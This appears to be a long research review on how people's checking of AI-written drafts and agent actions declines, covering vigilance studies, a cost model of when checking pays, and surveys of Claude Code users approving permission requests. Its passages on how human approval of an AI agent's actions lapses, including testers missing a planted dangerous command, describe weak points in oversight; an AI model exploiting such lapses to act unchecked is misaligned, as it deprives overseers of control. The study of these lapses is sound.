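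For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures than participants whose automation varied. The constant group included people with an unreliable routine, so the rarity of failures on average probably can't explain the whole difference. People may settle into a fixed level of trust when a system behaves consistently, but keep reassessing one that doesn't.

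Parasuraman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants only had to monitor the system. Participants detected the failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. If boredom were the main cause of complacency, they should have done worst in this condition, because watching an automated routine check gauges is duller than flying a simulated aircraft.

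Competing demands explain this pattern better. Steering goes visibly wrong as soon as people neglect it, whereas neglecting the automated task usually has no consequences, so they attend to the steering. An employee who has to answer customers while approving AI-written summaries is in a similar position, because customers complain if they have to wait, but approving a summary without checking it usually draws no complaint.

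Monitoring can still fail when it is somebody's only task. Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do, yet they missed more signals as the watch went on. The 1993 study also didn't vary boredom separately from workload. Personality questionnaires provide some evidence of a link between boredom and complacency, but it is inconsistent. A 2021 review by the American research organisation MITRE includes a study of 40 students in which those more prone to boredom also scored higher on a scale of complacency potential, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review reports no such association. Being prone to boredom is also different from being bored by a particular task.

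In the circuit-board experiment, however, nobody had a second task, so competing demands can't explain why people missed more defects after the robot had checked the boards. Boredom doesn't easily explain it either, since both groups did the same monotonous search for the same length of time. Searching boards with nothing left to find may have been duller, but the researchers didn't ask about boredom. So attention can apparently slip when people have another task to attend to, or when an earlier check makes the current one seem unnecessary or unlikely to find anything.

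### What practice and training can change

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which leads people to miss problems the system fails to report (errors of omission) and to follow its advice when it is wrong (errors of commission). Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

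More specific training can help with part of the problem. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that such failures might occur.

The people who had experienced missed alarms were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones as often as the others did. Similarly, in Becker and colleagues' search experiment, planting extra Ts helped people find Ts but not Os. A reader who has been misled by an omission in an AI summary might start checking for omissions but still accept invented facts.

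### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the robot and flight simulator studies, people looked for faults on a screen. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied professionals making judgements like those they make at work. He hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew each applicant's actual score.

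Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from an AI system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and their instructions stated its accuracy. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

The recruiters followed the 85% system's recommendations about 74% of the time and the 75% system's about 53% of the time. Those with the better system also spent much less time on each application. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent HBS AI Institute article about the study, also describes people with the better AI as moving faster and delegating more.

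Recruiters who had no AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the better AI spent about a second and a half less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, while those with the worse AI spent nine or ten seconds more. So the better AI did not clearly reduce effort, and most of the gap between the two AI groups arose because people with the worse AI worked harder. They didn't click on significantly more sections of the applications, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already opened, or about whether to believe the AI.

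The extra effort had little effect on the decisions. Recruiters made the right choice 72% of the time without AI, about 74% with the better system and about 75% with the worse one. The difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also gave credit for justified confidence, recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher than those with the better AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Dell'Acqua's claim that worse AI can lead to better decisions depends on this second measure.

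Experience did not reliably help here either. More experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones when they had the better AI, and did better only when they had the worse one. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that they were more willing to reject the AI's advice, which helps when the advice is often wrong.

Jason Collins criticised the study in a 2024 blog post, *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?* He notes that, besides stating different accuracies, the instructions described one system as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other as having performed "well" with "some". This wording might have changed how people behaved. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

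### When a missed error counts as complacency

Dell'Acqua explains the recruiters' behaviour with a mathematical model in which people investigate an application only if the AI's recommendation leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. More accurate AI leaves less doubt, so they investigate less often. People in this model are using their time reasonably, so it seems odd to call them complacent.

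In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the laboratory research, arguing that missed errors don't prove complacency, because someone with several things to watch will miss some signals even with the best possible strategy. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would look at the automated task, then show that the real operator looked less often.

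Suppose a warning light comes on for ten seconds when an automated system fails, and the operator's other duties make it best to check the light every 20 seconds. An operator who keeps to this schedule will miss half the warnings. One who checks every 40 seconds will miss three-quarters of them and is complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard. One who checks every ten seconds will catch every warning but neglect other duties. A supervisor can't tell from the number of misses alone which of the three is doing the job properly.

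The 1993 flight-simulation study doesn't meet this standard, because it measured how many failures people detected and didn't compare how often they looked with an ideal rate. The participants with variable automation showed that a higher detection rate was possible, but they may have steered or managed fuel less well to achieve it.

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson made the missing comparison in 2004, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks in a flight simulation. Under this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Theirs is the only one of these studies that meets Moray and Inagaki's test. It found that people monitored reliable automation more efficiently over time, which doesn't support the usual account of complacency.

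The circuit-board experiment reveals a weakness in Moray and Inagaki's standard, which judges complacency by how much people look. Cymek and colleagues didn't calculate an ideal strategy, but they recorded how much people looked, and those paired with the robot looked as much as those who worked alone. By that measure they were no more complacent, yet they missed more defects. The standard works well for a warning light, which a person can take in at a glance, but less well for a page of text, because a reader can reach the bottom having taken in very little.

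The recruiters' bonus depended on accuracy, so it is easy to estimate roughly how often they should have overruled the AI. Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it on every application. Unless they could tell which recommendations were wrong, they should rarely have overruled it. They overruled it about a quarter of the time, which lowered their accuracy to 74%. They were too reluctant to rely on the AI, which is the opposite of complacency. Recruiters with the worse AI spent almost 50% longer on each application than people with no AI, and were about as accurate as that AI would have been on its own.

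## A cost model: when is checking worth the time?

Applying Moray and Inagaki's standard to AI-written drafts requires working out how much checking is worth doing. *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 paper by the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo, proposes a way to calculate this. A worker who follows its model stops checking low-stakes work long before high-stakes work, even though the model leaves out boredom.

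### The threshold

Suppose an AI system's draft contains an error with probability q. If it does, a worker who looks for the error needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it and R minutes to repair it. If the error escapes, somebody loses c minutes to it later. The worker wants to minimize the expected total time, including time lost to escaped errors.

In this model, the worker searches steadily with no idea where the error might be, so the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%. B. O. Koopman used the same formula in a 1946 report for the US Navy on search.

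Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error is q·e^(−V/κ). If it does, the next minute will reveal the error with a probability of roughly 1/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, because the worker repairs the error and nobody has to deal with the consequences. The next minute therefore saves an average of

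q·e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ minutes.

At the start V is zero, so the first minute saves q(c − R)/κ. This is more than one minute only if q is above the threshold

q† = κ/(c − R).

Below the threshold, checking costs more than it saves from the very first minute. Above it, the worker should continue until another minute would save exactly one minute, which happens after

V = κ ln(q/q†) minutes.

By then the chance of an unfound error has fallen to q†, so an error escapes in that share of drafts. As long as the worker still checks, a more accurate AI system does not reduce this share, because the worker responds by checking for less time.

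### Two documents with the same error rate

Suppose a wrong figure in a financial brief would take ten hours to sort out, and a wrong date in meeting minutes would take one hour. For both documents, let κ = 5, R = 10 and q = 5%.

| | Financial brief (c = 600) | Meeting minutes (c = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold error rate | 0.85% | 10% |
| Time saved by the first minute of checking | 5.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
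| Best checking time | 8.9 minutes | None |
| Drafts with an escaped error | 0.85% | 5% |
| Expected cost per draft | 14.4 minutes | 3 minutes |

The last row gives the total expected time for checking, repairs and escaped errors. Errors escape from the meeting minutes almost six times as often as from the brief, but reading the meeting minutes as carefully as the brief would raise their total expected time from 3 minutes to 9.8.

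Now let the AI system improve, so that its error rate falls from 20% to 0.5% on both documents.

| Error rate | Checking time, brief | Checking time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | None |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | None |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | None |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | None |
| 0.5% | None | None |

The worker stops reading the meeting minutes when the error rate falls to 10%, but stops reading the brief only when it falls below 0.85%. Low stakes alone are therefore enough to make checking disappear first on minor work. Whether checking also declines most there depends on whether the decline is measured as a share of checking time or in minutes. As the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the worker cuts all 3.5 minutes of checking on the meeting minutes, but cuts 6.9 minutes on the brief while still checking part of it.

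### Adding tedium

Lijo's model counts a dull minute the same as an interesting one. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, multiplies each minute of checking by a weight w. If w is 2, the worker dislikes one minute of checking as much as two minutes of ordinary work. With this weight, the threshold becomes wκ/(c − R).

With w = 2, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 1.7% for the brief and from 10% to 20% for the minutes. Doubling the weight on tedium cuts κ ln 2, or about 3.5 minutes, from any check that was at least that long. At an error rate of 20%, the brief still gets 12.3 minutes of checking, but the check on the low-stakes minutes drops from 3.5 minutes to no checking at all.

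In this extension, checking time depends on w and c − R only through their ratio. Making the check twice as tedious has the same effect as halving c − R, so an observer who knows only how long people spend checking can't tell tedium from low stakes. Enough tedium can also stop people from checking serious work. At an error rate of 5%, the worker stops checking the brief once a minute of checking feels like about six.

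Boredom is a real burden on the worker, so skipping a check because it is dull can be reasonable. Skipping it is a mistake if the people an error would harm would gladly have paid the worker to put up with the boredom.

### Wrong beliefs and other people's time

So far the model has assumed that the worker knows the error rate and that all the time lost to an escaped error is the worker's own. The next table changes each assumption in turn for the financial brief. The true error rate is still 5%, tedium is back to normal, and the last column counts everyone's time.

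| Worker | Checking time | Drafts with an escaped error | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the error rate and bears all 600 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 14.4 minutes |
| Believes the error rate is 1% | 0.8 minutes | 4.2% | 26.3 minutes |
| Bears only 60 of the 600 minutes | None | 5% | 30 minutes |

The worker who believes the error rate is 1% appears productive, because each draft takes about eight minutes less. But the extra errors that slip through waste about 20 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 12. Lijo's general formula for this loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the true error rate divided by the rate the worker believes. With κ = 5, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with 7 for overestimating it tenfold.

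The worker who bears only 60 minutes has not made that mistake, and better information about the AI system would not change the decision. Skipping the check saves this worker about 7 minutes per draft and loses other people about 22 minutes.

Skipping a check is efficient when the true error rate is below the threshold that counts everyone's costs. For the brief, that threshold is 0.85%. Between 0.85% and 10%, the worker in the last row still skips checks, and other people lose more than the worker gains.

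Meeting minutes may well fall into this gap. If twelve people on a mailing list each lose five minutes to a wrong date, they lose an hour in total, but the organiser may lose only the few minutes it takes to send a correction. If fixing the error beforehand would take longer, say ten minutes, an organiser who counts only their own time has no reason to do it, even after noticing the error.

Legal liability is one way to shift these costs back to whoever skipped the check. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, compares making AI developers liable for harm from false output with making operators liable. In its theoretical analysis, operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the AI systems.

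### How many clean drafts justify skipping?

A worker who wants to stop checking the briefs needs evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, such as a run of drafts that somebody has examined thoroughly and found clean. If the error rate were exactly at the threshold, 5/590, the chance of k clean drafts in a row would be (1 − 5/590)^k, which drops below 5% only when k reaches 352. The worker therefore needs at least 352 clean drafts in a row to conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the threshold.

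These audits have to be much more thorough than ordinary checks. With κ = 5, finding 99% of errors takes 23 minutes per draft, or about 135 hours for all 352. If the worker finds an error, they need to audit more than 352 drafts. Even a system that is good enough may fail the test. One with half the threshold error rate would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only about 22% of the time.

At a threshold of 10%, the meeting minutes need just 29 clean drafts to justify skipping checks. An organiser with one meeting a week could collect those in about seven months. Somebody who needs one financial brief a week would take almost seven years to collect enough clean drafts, and would probably be using a different AI system by then. Skipping checks on low-stakes work is therefore fairly quick to justify, provided that somebody has added up the stakes correctly.

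### Do people weigh these costs?

The most direct evidence that people do comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five online experiments, a total of 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually wrong one time in five. In four of the experiments, the researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

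Without an explanation, people could check a suggestion only by solving the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as we would expect if they were avoiding longer checks. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers highlighted the AI's route, because they could follow the line and see whether it went through a wall. Describing the route in words did not help, presumably because tracing "left, up, right" through a large maze is hard work. In one version the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

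To test the effect of stakes, the researchers gave 114 people the largest mazes and paid a bonus of $0.01 for each correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. But highlighting the route had a larger effect (an estimate of 2.47 in the statistical models) than the fiftyfold increase in pay (0.93). Making errors easier to spot may therefore help more than raising the bonus, although a different bonus or kind of explanation could change the comparison.

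Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that the task was low-stakes and that the participants were crowd workers, some of whom enjoyed the task. The experiments varied how hard the checking was but not how boring. The bonus went to the person who did the checking, so the result provides little evidence about how people check when others bear the consequences of errors.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost never declined to answer a question. Paying them for accuracy made their answers more accurate but did not significantly change how often they declined.

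People also respond to how likely an error seems. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Yet they gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. Dell'Acqua's recruiters similarly overruled the better AI system too often.

Outside such experiments, it can be hard to tell whether people trust an AI system too much or simply don't mind a mistake. Lijo discusses a study in which researchers deliberately gave consultants a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26 minutes on average and were right 60% of the time, while those without GPT-4 took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if somebody could correct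 a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants who used GPT-4 may have overestimated it, or they may have thought a wrong answer in an experiment would do little harm.

### AI systems as checkers

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers and collected no data on people. Each reviewer, a separate session of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a brief with nine figures from three companies' quarterly accounts. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. A full check would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contained an error.

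When the reviewers were told the true error rate, they nearly always checked all nine figures or none. At a 2% error rate, about three in four checked nothing. At 5%, 54% checked everything, and at 10% and above, all of them did. The basic model instead implies that checking increases gradually as the error rate rises. Partial checks would have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

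Lijo then told reviewers that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. They checked about 7 fewer of the 9 figures, and a wrong figure got past them in 22.5% of the briefs. None did when reviewers were told the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes through missed errors.

Telling the AI system to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but then looked nothing up.

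Reviewers always corrected the figure when they looked up a line that would have exposed the error, so errors escaped only when they had not looked one up. The people who inspected circuit boards after the robot, by contrast, seemed to look at defects without noticing them.

The AI reviewers were mostly following the arithmetic in their instructions, so their behaviour is weak evidence about human checkers. But it does show that a false belief about the error rate can cause this pattern even when tedium isn't part of the calculation.

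The same study includes a case where skipping the check made sense. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper AI system that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs can be treated as independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worth the time. Lijo could know the review wasn't worth the time only because somebody had counted the errors.

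### From doing the work to not looking at it

In Lijo's model, the worker has already delegated the task. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also models the decision to delegate. The worker chooses how often to give a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result. The best choice is always one of three options: do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking.

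The worker gains or loses the same amount from each delegated task, so the worker does best by delegating all of them or none. A slight change in the AI system's accuracy can move a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task unchecked. The worker then stops paying attention to the work all at once, and a manager who expected checking to slip gradually could easily miss the change.

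The worker in this model is rational and judges the AI system accurately, but the institution can still end up worse off because it loses more from a mistake than the worker does. A more capable AI system can increase the harm if it leads people who are bad at spotting errors to start delegating. If workers also overestimate the system, more of them cause this harm.

Under this model, boredom with a task could also reduce checking, even if the checking itself is pleasant. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task by hand. The more burdensome the task, the more attractive it is to delegate and the less the worker gains from finding an error. Huang and colleagues don't discuss tedium, but it could be part of that burden. Someone who hates writing minutes might avoid reading the AI system's version closely for fear of having to write them by hand.

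To show how real data could supply the model's quantities, the researchers used records of a clinician who had assessed 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician fully matched the experts' answers in 17 cases alone and in 15 with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. The two-case difference is too small to mean much, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

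### Paying people to check

An employer could try to close the gap between the worker's costs and everybody's costs by paying for careful checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who found that this gets more expensive as AI systems become more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

In a simplified example, a check takes nine minutes and always finds any error. The worker values a minute at $1, and the employer pays a bonus for every correct draft. Checking helps the worker earn the bonus only when the draft contains an error. At an error rate of 5%, the bonus has to be $180 for a check to be worth the worker's time, and at 0.5% it has to be $1,800. The employer also has to pay the bonus for nearly every draft, because most drafts are correct whether or not anybody checks them.

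*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/q. More complicated schemes, such as bonuses for reaching a target, may cost less, but the cost of any scheme based only on accuracy still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

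Their solution is to plant errors and pay people for catching them. If the employer plants an error in one draft in twenty and pays $180 for each one caught, a worker who checks everything earns an average of $9 per draft, however rare the real errors are. The worker can't tell which drafts contain planted errors without checking them.

Yin and colleagues tested this with calculations that assume perfectly rational workers. Real workers might improve only at finding the kinds of error the employer plants, as people did in Becker and colleagues' letter searches.

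*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently of the AI. It starts from a calculation much like Lijo's, in which accepting AI advice can be rational even for a person who is more accurate than the AI, because deciding independently takes effort.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, organisations that find vigilance too expensive may delay using advanced AI tools, choose less reliable ones that keep people engaged, or rely entirely on AI and accept occasional failures. For routine documents, relying entirely on AI is probably the most common choice, since it costs nothing upfront and can happen without anyone deciding on it.

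### What the model leaves out

Lijo's model assumes that each draft contains at most one error, that checking raises no false alarms, that repairs always work, and that the worker decides in advance how long to check. Relaxing these assumptions mostly changes the numbers rather than the direction of the results. When Lijo tried other formulas for how detection improves with time, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate. But in all 12 comparisons, workers who trusted the AI system too much spent no more time checking than well-informed workers and let through at least as many errors.

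A more serious problem is that the formula holds κ constant, however rare errors are and however long the person has been working. If the prevalence effect applies to readers of AI text, κ actually rises as the AI system improves, and a person who checks for the time given by the formula will miss more errors than it predicts. The formula also doesn't account for someone who spends nine minutes on a brief without taking much of it in.

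The model also treats each draft separately. But if an AI system misspells a client's name in every set of minutes, finding the error once can prevent it in a hundred later drafts. The first few checks of a new kind of work are therefore worth more than the threshold implies, and they give the worker some idea of the error rate.

Finally, checking can help people keep the skills they need to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers whose skills fade unless they deal with the AI system's failures. The more reliable the system is, the fewer failures they can learn from, and the more cases they have to work on themselves to stay competent. In its radiology example, radiologists would need to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the machine. Checking correct output may also teach them something, which would lower that share, but the share would still rise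 with reliability unless such checks taught as much as diagnosing a failure. The need to maintain skills is a reason to keep checking medical scans even when the error rate is below Lijo's threshold, but it hardly matters for meeting minutes, since most people can recognise a wrong date without practice.

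## Two workplace surveys: what people delegate and what they leave unchecked

A cost model can describe how a sensible worker would divide up the work, but finding out what workers actually do requires asking or watching them. Two surveys from 2025 asked them. One covers staff at an AI company and is most useful for learning which tasks people delegate. The other covers a wide range of office jobs and asks people why they did or didn't think critically about AI output.

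### What Anthropic's staff delegate

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, respondents said 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves.

This is weaker evidence that people delegate what bores them than it seems, because it lacks a comparison. Respondents also said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but nobody asked how much of the other 41% they disliked. If they disliked 44% of that too, they were using Claude for 59% of the work they disliked and 59% of the rest. If they disliked only 10% of it, they were using Claude for about 86% of the work they disliked and 47% of the rest.

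The 44% is also a rough figure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered only five answers, from "0-20%" to "80-100%", so the average depends on what number Anthropic assigned to each range. People can also dislike a task because it is frustrating or difficult, not just because it is monotonous.

The interviews are clearer about what people delegate. One person said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Others delegated tasks where quality hardly mattered, such as throwaway code for an experiment, and kept difficult design problems for themselves. Many chose tasks whose results they could check easily. They also delegated self-contained tasks, and simple ones in areas they didn't know well. One person didn't usually use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes by hand.

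### Dull to do but quick to check

Delegating work because it is boring fits the claim that checking slips first on tedious, low-stakes work, but delegating it because it is easy to check counts against that claim. Someone who chooses a task for that second reason presumably plans to check the result, and under Lijo's model a quick check is worth doing even when errors are fairly rare.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to rename a function in 300 files and then runs the project's automatic tests. Renaming the function by hand would be very tedious, but running the tests is easy and takes a minute. If most of the tedious work people delegate is like this, they could keep checking it reliably. Meeting minutes are harder to check, because a thorough check requires remembering the meeting or replaying the recording.

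"Easy to check" could also mean that a glance seems good enough. One engineer described delegating tasks that they could "relatively easily sniff-check on correctness", which might mean a fast but adequate test or only a glance. People who delegate work in unfamiliar areas may also be unable to judge the result. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

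More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They said they usually worked closely with Claude and checked its output, particularly when the work was complex or the stakes were high. That fits the idea that people check less when the stakes are low. But the question was about how much they *could* delegate, and some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking while others took it to mean light checking. Anthropic didn't ask how often people checked Claude's output or how boring they found it.

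Respondents had to give their names, so some may have been reluctant to tell their employer that they used code they hadn't read. About half of them answered a general invitation on internal message channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about Claude.

Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. Some of this work was useful but tedious, such as writing documentation and tests. If nobody would have written a set of instructions by hand, the alternative to an unchecked AI version is having no instructions, so comparing it with a carefully checked human version would be misleading. The AI version could still do harm if it is wrong, because a colleague may follow it when they would otherwise have asked somebody.

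### Approving an AI agent's actions

Besides boredom, growing trust might lead people to check less over time. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed even on their daily commute, trusting that it had considered all the options. In Anthropic's records of its staff's coding sessions, people also stepped in less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of messages people sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People may have been paying less attention, or Claude may have needed less guidance.

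The staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. By default it used to ask for permission before each action, though users could let it proceed automatically. In a study of Claude Code users that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*.

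Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often: the rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing permission, so they seldom need to interrupt it. Once they turn on automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Experienced users may therefore have switched from one kind of checking to another.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, gives another explanation. Manual approval was the default, so some people may simply have changed the settings to suit them as they got to know the product. People who distrust Claude Code may also give up on it long before their 750th session.

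Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Permission requests are frequent, repetitive and mostly routine, whereas a plan determines what the whole session will produce and is probably more interesting to read. We would expect roughly this pattern if people check less carefully when the material is dull and each item seems minor.

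But perfect checking would produce the same numbers if 3% of the requests and 39% of the plans deserved rejection. People also reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want.

In a separate test of how often people catch a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

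This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, and the rarity of dangerous commands may have contributed to the misses, as in the baggage experiments. People might do better outside the study, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline may also partly reflect which testers were still approving requests by then, since those who click quickly may get through more. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated safety check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It didn't plant any bad plans, so the study can't show whether people check plans better.

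A dangerous command can destroy weeks of work, so the testers' misses weren't low-stakes errors. But each request looks minor because nearly all the others were harmless, so people may treat them all as low-stakes, including the dangerous ones.

Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used automatic approval by default, with software screening Claude's actions for dangerous ones. New users on these plans get automatic approval without choosing it, so future counts of its use will be a much weaker measure of how much people trust Claude.

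People can give an AI agent more freedom and still care about the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions were more likely to succeed. Anthropic used AI systems to judge expertise and success from the transcripts, so these ratings are imperfect, but the findings suggest that people who know a subject well can delegate more of the work and get better results.

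### Why office workers don't think critically

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks they had done with AI and said whether they had thought critically during each one and why. After the researchers removed vague and duplicate answers, 936 examples remained, and people reported critical thinking in 555 of them (59%).

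Participants used the term "critical thinking" for setting a goal, rewording a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email, as well as checking for errors, so they probably checked for errors in fewer than 59% of cases. But some may have read a short email, found nothing wrong and not thought of that as critical thinking.

The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes, to see what predicted critical thinking. Participants had rated their confidence in the AI system's ability to do each task on a five-point scale. The coefficient for this rating was −0.69, so each extra point of confidence roughly halved the odds of critical thinking (e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.5), with everything else in the model held constant. For a person with a 59% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point would lower the chance to 42% and two more points to 27%.

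Self-confidence had the opposite association. Each extra point of confidence in their ability to do the task multiplied people's odds by about 1.3, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output multiplied them by about 1.4. General trust in AI made almost no difference once the model accounted for confidence in the AI on the particular task.

The result for confidence in AI may mean that people sensibly skip checks when an error is unlikely, or that they overestimate the AI. Nobody measured errors in these tasks to find out which. Skipping checks may also keep people confident, because those who never read the output closely find few errors. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causation.

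They found no significant effect of task type, but the types were creating something, working with information and getting advice. A legal letter and a social media post both count as creating something, so the result is little evidence for or against the idea that people check tedious or low-stakes work less.

The written explanations are more informative. The table lists the main reasons people gave for not thinking critically and the explanation each seems to fit best. One person could give several reasons.

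| Reason | People (of 319) | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI system | 83 | Errors seem rare |
| Had difficulty inspecting the output, for instance from lack of knowledge | 58 | Lack of skill |
| Considered the task trivial | 55 | Low stakes |
| Lacked time | 44 | Competing demands |
| Used the output only for a secondary purpose | 14 | Low stakes |
| Didn't consider it part of their job | 11 | Someone else will check |

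Tasks people called trivial included writing social media posts and summarising meeting minutes. By contrast, 116 people said possible bad outcomes had prompted them to think critically, so by their own account, stakes affect how carefully people check.

High personal stakes can apparently also outweigh tedium. One participant used ChatGPT to help write up her professional development as a pharmacist, a task many people would find tedious. She double-checked the entry because a reviewer would read it and she thought a mistake might get her suspended.

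The reasons Lee and colleagues describe don't include boredom. This is only weak evidence that boredom doesn't matter, because they didn't ask about it directly and people may rather call a task trivial than admit it bored them. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and, confident that it could, "just never thought about it". The task was simple, an error probably seemed unlikely and harmless, and checking may also have been dull. An explanation written afterwards can't show which of these mattered most.

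Some of the other reasons have little to do with the task. A sales representative skipped careful checking because they had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job. They might have skipped it on interesting messages too. Another participant, who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns, left the checking to colleagues whose job it was. This is an efficient division of labour if the colleagues do check, but mistakes could get through if they assume the writer has already caught the obvious ones.

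The table counts the reasons people gave in their own words, so it doesn't reliably rank the causes. Someone who didn't mention time pressure may still have been in a hurry. Fifty-five participants (17%) mentioned triviality, but the share who skip checks on trivial tasks could be much higher.

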